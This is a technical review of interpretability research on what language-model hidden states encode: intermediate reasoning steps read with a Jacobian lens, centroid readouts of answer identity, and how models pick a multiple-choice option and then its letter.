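The leg-counting prompt shows that the middle layers can hold something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to find it. Like the logit lens, the J-lens turns a state into a ranked list of words, but it first translates the state into the final layer's coordinates.

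To build the translation, the researchers calculated, for each layer, how a slight change to each number in a state would alter the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J, per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the output layer. If J left every state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because J is an average, the method shows which words a state tends to lead to across many contexts, including words the model isn't about to write.

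When the researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens associates each word with a direction in the space of states. The researchers measured how far each state extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

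They repeated this on 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping in another item of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new item became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage to the state is unlikely to explain this, since it would not be expected to favor the answer that fits the new item.

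Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction contained some of the answer, 8, so that swapping spider for ant also swapped 8 for 6, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth. Intermediate results also appeared before the answer in a calculation with two intermediate steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the model, 42 a little later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

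Another objection is that the lens may find only a by-product of the real computation. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate step without using the lens. They averaged the states for different prompts that implied the step, then subtracted the average across all the steps. They split this vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept the swap from altering the lens directions for that step. A probe could therefore read the intermediate step from the large remainder and still miss most of what the model was using.

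The question's wording doesn't supply "spider", so it isn't the topic in the sense defined earlier, and it isn't the answer either. But its label depends entirely on the question. It is the named entity in "How many legs does a spider have?" and the answer in "Which animal spins webs?" If a model uses much the same direction in all three cases, a probe for "spider" can't distinguish them. Whether the model encodes topic and answer separately then depends on whether it also marks the concept's role.

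Some of the swaps show that a model can represent an entity separately from what the question asks about it. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, using the same swap for each, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

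Information about a text can also be present in a form that the model doesn't use for every task. Given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the model's lens readings whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

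Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position had a similarly selective effect. The model still wrote fluently, but some of its continuations became more generic, losing predictions that depended on what it had inferred about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the lens directions sometimes carry topic in the ordinary sense, as well as intermediate steps.

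The lens has limits as a tool for reading topic. It has one direction per token, so a subject such as "high school macroeconomics" has no direction of its own. It is also selective by design. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that it approximates the best linear estimate of the model's average future output, and that the approximation is poor in early layers. In Qwen3-8B, the influence it measures came mostly from nearby tokens, which reflect the next few words, and from a few positions with unusually wide influence. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens is better than other linear methods at picking out features that change slowly along the text and affect the output. The lens could therefore easily miss a topic that is present in the hidden states but unlikely to be mentioned in the output.

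### Whether the topic survives the answer

The subject clusters dissolve about halfway through the network, and answers become readable at roughly the same depth, but this does not establish that the answer replaces the topic. The J-lens readings change later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they contain abstract concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and then mainly the next token. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top reading at several layers, but in the last few the lens showed only the next piece of the sentence.

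None of this shows that the topic has been lost. Clusters dissolve when something else starts to dominate the distances between states, and a word can fall in the lens's ranking because another has risen above it. Rana points out that states can move closer together in the directions that carry the answer while staying distinct in others. Rana also cites a mathematical result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same state. So in principle the whole question can be recovered from the last state, though perhaps not by a linear probe, and later layers may not use it.

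Rana suggests overwriting as a possible reason why moving a state towards another answer fails before the onset layer. The answer may reach the last position only at that layer and replace whatever the researcher added earlier. Rana didn't test this explanation. It concerns early traces of the answer, so the topic could survive even if the explanation is right.

There is some direct evidence that topic can be read from late layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained topic probes on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy peaked at 95.3% at layer 23 of 28 in one model and 95.7% at layer 28 of 32 in another. The paper suggests that topic needs more processing because it depends on many tokens. These peaks come far later than those of the subject clusters in Llama-3-8B, partly because a probe can use any direction that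 separates the topics, however small its effect on distances. But diffusion models generate text differently from Llama, and the probes don't show what happens to a question's topic once its answer appears.

Rana's questions would allow a better test. A researcher could take only those that a model answers with "Argentina" and train a probe at each layer to tell whether the question was about a person, a town or a film. High accuracy in the early layers would be unsurprising, because the question's wording indicates the category. The test is whether accuracy falls after the onset layer. Even if it did, the model might not have lost the topic, because the states at earlier positions would still hold it and attention could retrieve it for the next word of the reply.

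## Answer identity: states that gather by the answer the model gives

Rana's study provides the most direct evidence about answer identity, because its questions on different topics share answers. All 2,256 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each has one of 62 recurring answers (countries, cities, languages or sports). Models answer questions about famous subjects much more accurately than questions about obscure ones, so Rana drew roughly a third of the subjects from each of three popularity bands, based on how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them.

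Rana put the questions to four chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and a Qwen2.5 model. Each model also answered 4,323 rewordings and a multiple-choice version of every question with the options in four different orders, for a total of 15,603 prompts. Rana recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the reply began.

### How the readout works

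At each layer, Rana averages the states of all the training questions that a model answered in the same way:

centroid of Argentina = sum of the states of questions answered "Argentina" / number of those questions

The groups depend on the model's answer, so a question about a Chilean painter counts towards Argentina's centroid if the model wrongly answered "Argentina". A centroid needs at least five questions about at least three subjects. No subject appears in both the training and the test questions, so a match can't come from recognising the subject.

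Ordinary distance is a poor way to compare states with centroids, because a few directions vary enormously for reasons that may have nothing to do with the answer. Rana therefore *whitens* the states first, which means keeping the 128 directions in which the training states vary most and rescaling each one:

whitened coordinate = coordinate / √(0.9 × variance in that direction + 0.1 × average variance)

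A gap of 10 in a direction where states typically differ by 20 then counts for less than a gap of 2 in a direction where they typically differ by 1. The average variance is there to keep the division from magnifying directions where the states hardly vary.

Rana then finds the centroid nearest to each test state, considering only the centroids of answers of the right kind (countries for a question about a country, for example). *Readability* is the share of test questions for which the nearest centroid belongs to the answer the model gave.

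In Llama-3.1-8B, readability rose from 32% at one layer to 71% at the next. Rana defines the *onset layer* as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. If chance were 5% and the peak 91%, for example, the onset layer would be the first to reach 48%. In the four models, the onset layer falls between 47% and 71% of the way through the network.

The 39-point jump is evidence that the change is sudden. The existence of an onset layer doesn't show this, because any rising curve passes its halfway mark somewhere. After the jump, the states continue to gather by answer for about ten more layers, as the distance between groups with different answers grows relative to the spread within each group.

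Rana used two controls. One shuffles the answers among facts of the same kind, to show how well centroids of arbitrary groups would do. The other replaces the hidden states with the spelling of the question, represented by weighted counts of two- to four-character sequences. A name's spelling can be a strong clue to the answer, since a surname like Fernández makes Argentina more likely than Japan. But even before the onset, the hidden states predicted the model's answer better than spelling did.

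### Whether the centroids follow the question or the answer

If most of the questions that a model answered with "Argentina" were about people, for example, the Argentina centroid might reflect that topic rather than the answer. To test this, Rana built centroids from one type of question and tried them on others, so that a centroid based on questions about towns had to identify Argentina as the answer to questions about people or films. The centroids still worked, which they would not have done if they had captured only the topic.

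A language model wrote the rewordings, which test whether the centroids depend on particular phrases. Rana kept only the rewordings that named the subject exactly and mentioned no candidate answer, not even in a form such as "Argentine". The grouping by answer also held across wordings.

Another test uses questions that two models answer differently. If one model gives a painter's nationality as Argentine and another gives it as Chilean, the answers they are about to give differ, but the topic, the wording and the true answer are the same for both. Those three therefore can't explain why the first model's state is near its centroid for Argentina and the second's is near its centroid for Chile.

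These tests don't show whether the centroid represents the country Argentina or a plan to write the word "Argentina", because the two occur together in all of them. Questions about towns and painters may have different topics, but if the answer to both is Argentina, the model is about to write the same word.

Rana tried to separate the two by removing the directions that the output layer uses to score the answer words. The centroids could still identify the answer from what remained. This rules out the simplest version of the word-planning explanation, in which the state already points towards the word in the output layer's coordinates. But the middle layers could still hold a plan in a different form that later layers translate.

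Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict which option a model would choose. In the layers where they intervened, the probes' directions were about 65 to 70 degrees away from the output directions of the options' labels. Changing the states along the probes' directions still changed the model's choice. This is evidence that a state can control the coming reply without pointing mostly along the output directions of the words in it.

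A better test would separate the answer from the word. A researcher could ask for the reply in Spanish and in Japanese, or ask for the capital of the country Ponce was a citizen of. For the second question, the model needs Argentina as an intermediate step but should write "Buenos Aires". If the state still passed close to Argentina's centroid, the centroid would have to represent more than a plan to write the word "Argentina".

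### Moving a state from one answer to another

If a state's position among the centroids determines the reply, moving the state should change the reply. For questions that a model got wrong, Rana took the state at the last token of the prompt, subtracted the centroid of the answer given and added the centroid of the right answer. Haim and McNamee used the same kind of steering with months. Rana made the change once, at a single layer, while the model read the prompt, and the model then wrote its reply as usual. Rana tried this at seven depths, from 20% to 90% of the way through the network. Late in the network, the moves corrected 83% to 97% of errors, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 1% before the onset. The control was a random move of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction can disturb a reply.

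In these corrections, the researcher supplies the right answer by choosing which centroid to move the state to, so a corrected reply doesn't show that the model already had that answer. Moving the state to the centroid of another answer also changes the reply.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, had similar success with a different edit, but only for the first token of the answer. They tested eight models on questions about facts such as a person's birthplace. After the last layer, they set the state's component along the output direction of the right answer's first token to the level typical of the model's successes. That token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. But when the models wrote the rest, the full answer was right only 31% to 38% of the time.

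The most likely explanation for the difference is where the edit takes place. An edit after the last layer affects the choice of one token, and the edited state isn't available when the model generates the next one. An edit at 80% of the network's depth also changes what the remaining layers compute at that position, and later tokens can access those changes through attention. Rana's answers also come from a small closed set, so fewer errors are possible after a good start.

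The moves do not show that answer identity can be controlled separately from topic and commitment. As in the worked example with painters and towns, if the two groups of questions also differ in topic or commitment, the difference between their centroids reflects that too. The results cover only the reply, so a move that changed "Chile" to "Argentina" might also have made the model less certain or altered what its state encoded about the question's subject.

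The comparison between early and late moves has a problem too. If centroids are closer together in the early layers, the early moves are smaller and could fail for that reason alone. Rana checked this by rescaling every move to a fixed share of the typical length of a state at that layer, but only in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models.

### What is there before the onset

Research on how models recall facts suggests why early moves fail. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. Early layers gather information about the subject at the subject's own tokens, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later layers extract the answer there. In Llama-3-8B, the last-token states for different questions start out much alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, the similarity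 has fallen to about 0.2 for questions the model answers correctly.

This fits Rana's suggestion, mentioned earlier, that the answer reaches the last token late and overwrites whatever the researcher added. When the researcher makes an early move, most of the information that will determine the answer is still at the tokens for "Ponce", so an equally early move there might work.

However, the state at the last token already contains some information about the answer before the onset. Rana calls this a "weak trace", which understates a readability of up to 55%. If the trace were an early version of the answer, moving it should sometimes change the reply, but it almost never does. It could instead be a by-product. If it comes from what the model associates with the name, as Rana suggests, the later layers may still rely on the fuller information that arrives afterwards. In that case, answer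 identity would be decodable well before the model used it at that position.

Early states at the last token do affect the reply in other circumstances. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. They then copied the outputs of a group of early layers at the last token from the successful prompt into the failing one. This made the correct first token the most likely one in 21% to 45% of cases. Both prompts contained the same question, so the copied states may have carried information about the format rather than the answer. The experiment also replaced the output of many layers at once, which might be harder for later layers to override than a single push.

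The jump at the onset is much smaller for sports than for the other kinds of answer. Readability at 90% of the network's depth is also lower, at 63% to 90% compared with 89% to 94%. This is surprising because there are at most ten sports to choose from, which should make guessing easier. Rana points out that sports are the only answers that are not names, but they are also the smallest set, and it's impossible to tell which of these differences matters. All the sports questions also ask about the same relation, so there is no way to check whether their centroids work across topics. The result for countries, cities and languages may therefore not extend to answers that are ordinary words, let alone to explanations or opinions.

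### Near misses

Rana's centroids group states by the answer the model gives, whether or not it is right. If a model says that a Chilean painter was Argentine, the state is usually near the centroid for Argentina. The state may still contain information about the right answer, and Rana looked for this by separating *near misses* from *gaps*. In a near miss, the model gives the wrong answer on its own but can pick the right one from a list of options. In a gap, it can't pick the right one from a list either.

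Near misses are common even in much larger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. Models were also worse at answering questions that reversed the order in which the source mentioned two things, although they recognised the right answers to these questions just as well in multiple choice.

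To look for such facts in the hidden states, Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state at the onset layer. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. The rank separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with only 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the reply's tokens. The rank also did better than confidence when Rana looked at countries alone, so the result doesn't depend on differences between kinds of answer.

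A median rank of 1 means that, in at least one model, the state was closest to the right answer's centroid in at least half of the near misses, even though the model then gave a different answer. Either the right answer was ahead at the onset and the later layers reversed this, or the nearest centroid isn't a reliable guide to the model's preference when two answers are close. Readability at the onset layer of Llama-3.1-8B is 71%, so many such cases are possible.

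The hidden state therefore holds more information than the reply, but no more than the model's output probabilities. Rana also ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave to each one's first token, and this separated near misses from gaps equally well, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82. Anyone with access to those probabilities alone could have seen that the right answer was the runner-up.

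Some errors leave no such sign. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly associated with him. They counted an error as this type if blocking attention from the subject's tokens changed the model's output at least as much as it does, on average, for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, the states behind these errors largely overlapped with those behind correct answers. A probe on the last token separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for errors that didn't depend on the subject in this way. The probe seems to detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does whether or not the result is true.

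Kazei argues more generally that a model's states must encode a refusal at some point, because refusing is the model's decision. Correctness is a relation between the reply and the world, so the model doesn't have to represent it. The same applies to the answers in Rana's study, where the model has to represent the answer it gives in order to write it, but doesn't have to represent the true one. *Not One Belief* describes conversations with Qwen2.5-7B in which even the reading of a probe trained to detect truth moved with the answer the model kept.

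### Whether hidden states know more than the model says

Researchers have often claimed that a model's hidden states hold more information about the right answer than its output does, and one group has largely reversed its position. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) appended each candidate answer to a question and recorded the hidden state at the end. Using 50 questions, they subtracted the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then scored new candidates by how far their states extended in this direction. This beat the model's own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on tests of school science and general knowledge. But a revised version from October 2026, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, found that across 12 models, hidden states mostly held no more information about the right answer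 than the output did. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

Such a gap can appear easily. The original comparison scored each model by the probability of each candidate answer's wording, and the three smallest models got only 35% to 44% of the school science questions right. A correct answer can have a low probability because its phrasing is unusual, even if the model would choose it from a list, so beating that score doesn't require knowledge that is missing from the output.

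Park and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model all of the options. They trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the model's answer, using the same states. Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025), in *InnerThoughts*, went further and trained a small neural network to predict the true answer from the last-token states of all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. Their results seem to support the opposite conclusion, because the network beat the model on all six of their benchmarks. Put side by side, however, the two studies agree about factual questions:

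| Study | Benchmark | Model's own answers | Predicted from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| | MMLU, science and engineering | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| | BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| Chételat and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | MMLU (57 subjects) | 73.9% | 74.1% |
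| | MedMCQA (medicine) | 83.6% | 84.0% |
| | HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| | AQuA (algebra problems) | 36.5% | 47.2% |

The gains are close to zero on tests of factual knowledge and large on algebra, misconceptions and stereotypes. Chételat and colleagues trained their network on 68,226 algebra problems with known answers, so it could have learned to solve part of the problems itself. They similarly describe the network as an adapter that may help by learning skills the model lacks. The algebra gain therefore doesn't show that the model had already worked out the right answers without outputting them. Fine-tuning the model on the same data gave almost the same accuracy (48.5%), which is what we would expect if both methods taught new skills.

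Another network, however, received only the model's scores for the options and reached 37.1% on algebra, barely above the model's own accuracy. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the scores lacked. This information could have been the numbers in the problem or a partial result, which a trained network could combine into an answer that the model had never reached.

Learned habits might also explain part of the results on stereotypes. About half of the questions in that test don't give enough information to decide between two people, so the correct choice is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose this in only 13% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the test, and the probe in 38% to 51%. Unlike the model, the probe had been given labelled examples, which could have taught it that "undetermined" is often right. Park and colleagues propose instead that the model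 encodes the correct answer but a bias toward definite answers overrides it. Their intervention supports this to some extent. Making the states agree with the probe for the true answer raised the model's accuracy on the age questions from 59.9% to as much as 76.8%, but the intervention also used what the probe had learned from the labels.

In the three cases in their study where the probe disagreed with the model most often, the true answer and the model's answer did have different directions. The two sets of directions were 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in later layers. A readout of what the model will say can therefore differ from a readout of what is true, but on the factual tests the two mostly give the same predictions. Rana's questions are factual, which may be why grouping them by the model's answer captures so much.

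Ruscio and Thompson find that the right answer is sometimes present in a model's hidden states when the model answers a factual question wrongly. They trained a probe to distinguish the first token of the right answer from those of other answers to the same type of question. It succeeded in 27% to 31% of the models' failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. Failures in which the right answer was readable were no easier to correct. The researchers also used the logit lens to identify readable failures, and matched each with an unreadable one in which the right answer was about equally far behind. In all eight models, the readable failure was less likely to recover. Whether an answer can be read in the middle of the network is therefore a weak guide to how close the model was to giving it.

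Studies of error detection also find a little information in the hidden states that is missing from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of what probes could detect across 14 models, and that no method based on the output could recover the rest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), combining hidden states with several output signals raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.004 or less on a task where the output signals were already close to perfect.

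The strongest evidence against "mostly not" comes from *Inside-Out* (2025), which compares two ways of scoring possible answers to factual questions. One can use only the model's token probabilities, and the other can use its hidden states. The hidden states captured more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. Calderon and colleagues suggest that this apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts the model could state if prompted differently. On that view, the gap depends on how hard researchers have tried to elicit the answer by prompting.

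A hidden state can give a better estimate of some quantities than the model's reply, even when the state doesn't contain the answer. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear models to hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples. The linear models often estimated less common economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. A state that encodes roughly how rich and urban a region is would be enough to estimate its unemployment rate, even if the language model had never learned the figure.

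## Multiple choice: the chosen option and the letter that stands for it

Rana's tests couldn't fully separate the answer a model has chosen from a plan to write that answer's name. A multiple-choice question separates the two because the model may choose the option "black" but print the letter in front of it, and only the prompt connects that letter with black.

Matching an option to its letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and a model can lack it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% of questions right, about chance, when it had to produce the letter, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% and 65%. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*,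 tested copies of Olmo 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Their questions stated the answer outright, so the model only had to find its letter. Its score rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it still did poorly on harder questions.

A model can also favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimates this preference and corrects for it. The correction reduces the preference but hardly changes how often the models switch answers when the options change order, so letter preference explains only part of their inconsistency.

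### One question with its letters reassigned

Suppose a prompt says "This object is black", asks what colour the object is, and lists four options. A researcher then reassigns the letters but leaves the options where they are:

| Place in the list | Option | Usual letter | Reassigned letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | white | A | C |
| Second | grey | B | A |
| Third | black | C | D |
| Fourth | brown | D | B |

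Black is still the right answer and still third, but the correct reply changes from C to D.

Suppose the researcher has trained a probe on prompts with the usual letters. Its third class could mean either "the third option" or "the letter C", because the two coincide in every training example, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes. In the new prompt, the winning option is third but has the letter D. If the hidden state contains the option's place, the probe will still predict its third class, which is the right place but the wrong letter. If the state contains the letter, the probe will predict its fourth class, D. When the letters are random, the right option keeps its usual letter a quarter of the time, so a probe that reads only the place will still score about 25% on letters.

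Neither result would show that the state represents black. The probe has only four classes and the options differ from question to question, so no class can stand for a colour. In multiple choice, "the answer" could therefore mean the content of the chosen option, its place in the list or its letter.

### After the last option and before the letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They used 100 colour-copying questions like the one above and 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. An earlier version of the colour task named real objects, such as bananas, but they replaced the names with "this object" so that remembered facts about the objects couldn't help the models answer. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", which leaves the letter as the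 next token.

They first recorded the state at the line break after every option and trained a probe on the science questions to predict whether that option was right. The probe was weak in the early layers, improved through the middle and stayed strong to the end. Without retraining, it also picked the right colour every time on the colour task across layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. Training on science matters because a probe trained on the colour task could succeed just by detecting that a word in the option had appeared in the question.

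At the line break after option A, the model hasn't yet processed the other three options, so a probe there can detect how well A fits the question but not which of the four the model will choose. To look for the choice, Wong and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the chosen option from states after the last option, at the line break that follows it and at each token of "Answer: (". With the usual letters, the choice became predictable at the line break in the middle layers. At the answer tokens, it stayed hard to predict until the later layers, where the probe's accuracy rose sharply.

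They then reassigned the letters and tested the same probe without retraining it, scoring its predictions once for the place of the winning option and once for its letter:

| Readout position | Scored for place | Scored for letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | High in the middle layers | Low at every layer |
| Just before the letter | Low | Close to perfect in the late layers |

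The models therefore seem to select a position in the list soon after reading the options, and to determine its letter only just before they output it. Wong and colleagues describe the early signal as the winner in "content space", although the probe reads the option's position. They also describe the training labels both as the correct option and as the one the model selects, so the results don't separate the correct answer from the model's answer.

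The two rows of the table would lead to different claims about when the answer appears. A researcher who recorded states only at the line break would report that it appears in the middle layers, and one who recorded only the final token would report that it appears late. Both would be right about the same model and question. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the readout position and whether "the answer" refers to a place or a letter. Rana's onset layers, for example, apply only to the last token of the prompt.

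### Which of these signals the model uses

To find out whether the models use what the probes read, Wong and colleagues patched states from an original prompt into an altered one with a different correct letter. They measured the effect as

faithfulness = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the logit of the original prompt's correct letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original logit.

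They first replaced only the part of the state that the winner probe reads. This had almost no effect on the letter at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer", but at the final bracket the effect rose sharply and exceeded 1. Although the probe could already read the winner's place at the line break, the model may rely on other information there, or it may go back to its judgements of the individual options when it needs the letter.

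Another experiment supports the second possibility. In an example prompt, the right option is white, with the letter A, and grey has the letter B. The researchers swapped either the two letters or the two options, which made B the correct reply. They then copied states from the line breaks after the options in the original prompt into the altered one, matching them by letter or by content. Matching by letter moves the state after option A to the line break after grey, which is now option A. Matching by content moves the state after white to the new line break after white. In each case, they copied either the whole state or just its score along the direction of the first probe, which detects whether an option is right.

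| What they copied | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, options swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Score, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Whole state, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the score is tied to the letter, but a simpler explanation is that it marks an option as right. White has a high score in both prompts, so copying its score from one to the other changes very little. Copying scores between matching letters instead gives white's high score to grey and grey's low score to white, and Llama then moves most of the way towards grey's letter. This is good evidence that the models at least partly use their judgements of individual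 options.

In the last row, only the letters changed. White stayed in the same place, so its two states differed mainly in the letter before it. Copying the whole state made Llama favour the old letter (1.02), so the state after an option seems to contain that option's letter long before the model prints anything. The information about which letter is chosen appears late.

Both models are small, and every prompt used the same layout. A single direction may also capture only part of how a model evaluates an option, which could be why the scores in Qwen had less effect.

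### The same process seen from the last token

Wiegreffe and colleagues had earlier studied only the last token of the prompt. They used Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and the original colour task. They moved the right option, for example from A to B, and patched the last token's state from one version of the prompt into the other, one layer at a time.

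In Olmo, patching layer 24 of 32 switched the predicted letter, and a single attention head caused the effect. In the logit lens, the letter appeared slightly later, and its score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The perceptrons raised the scores of all four letters together, so mainly attention put one ahead of the others. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the choice of letter to a few middle layers, although layer 24 is three quarters of the way through the model.

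When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the correct letter only at layer 29. Similarly, when the two prompts in a patching experiment used different letters, the patch promoted the new letter decisively only from layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may carry the position of the correct option and layer 29 its letter.

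The two studies are consistent if a model evaluates the options while reading them, attention later brings the chosen option's place in the list to the last token, and the model then looks up the letter. The choice would then reach the last token at layer 24, but the model may have made it earlier at another position. Patching only the last token can't distinguish a choice made there from one made elsewhere and moved there. However, this account combines results from different models, and Wong and colleagues didn't trace individual attention heads.

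Lieberum and colleagues found heads in the 80-layer Chinchilla that could link the right option to its letter. A head in layer 24 attends from the last token to the text of the right option. Others, including one in layer 40, then attend to that option's letter and copy it to the output. These later heads rely only partly on an option's place in the list. A simplified version of them, built from prompts with the letters A to D, recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance when random capitals labelled the options. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar heads that select a letter by the meaning of its option instead of its place.

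*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether place and letter can be controlled separately. Suppose the right option is third in a prompt with the letters A to D, and first in another prompt with the letters Q, Z, R and X. Copying only the place from the second prompt into the first should produce A, the letter of the first option there. Copying only the letter should produce Q. The researchers trained a search to find directions in the hidden state that produce each result. At the best layer, copying along these directions gave the expected answer in 84% to 100% of cases for place and 94% to 100% for letter, depending on the model and dataset.

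In Gemma 2, the answer's place in the list was first available at the right option's letter, in the middle layers, and then at the last token. The letter comes before the text of its option, so the state there can't yet reflect whether the option is right. The search probably found a marker there, such as "third in the list", which the model uses once it has chosen an option. The high scores are also partly due to the method, because the search optimises directions to produce the result being tested. It could use half of the state's dimensions for the letter, and 16 directions for the place. Still, those 16 were enough to change the place without bringing over the other prompt's letters.

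### Picking the right options or the wrong ones

Hidden states can also differ between prompts with the same question, options and correct answer. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B to reason step by step and then pick either the correct options or the wrong ones. They used 4,607 questions from MMLU and 1,015 from a Chinese medical benchmark. They added a token with no trained meaning to the end of each prompt and recorded the hidden state at that token.

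In Qwen, the states for the two instructions overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle and became harder to separate towards the end. Shuffling the labels removed this pattern. The researchers intervened on the layers with the clearest separation, which were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and layers 21 to 40 in GLM, the entire second half of that model's 40 layers.

At each of these layers, they replaced the state at the extra token with the state from the same question under the other instruction. This corrected more answers than it made wrong, raising accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and instruction. The models also became more likely to get the same questions right under both instructions. Substituting random states or zeros disrupted the replies much more.

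The two sets of states can't differ in topic, because both prompts contain the same question. A preference for a particular option is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the right option varies while the states separate by instruction across the whole set. The difference is best described as *task framing*, or what the model has to do with the options. The states may only reflect whether the instruction contained the word "correct" or "wrong". Gao and colleagues add that they may reflect the subject area, the model's uncertainty or its strategy for answering.

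It is less clear why the swap changes answers. If the new state carried the instruction, a model that should list the correct options might list the wrong ones. The scoring could hide this, because the researchers converted every reply into a list of correct options and a list of wrong ones before marking it. The swap might also help by combining information from two runs. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 80.3% with the better of the two swaps, and 80.2% with a vote among its answers to the original prompts and no swap. Combining the two swapped runs scored 81.6%. Swapping states between two wordings of the same instruction would help show whether the framing matters.

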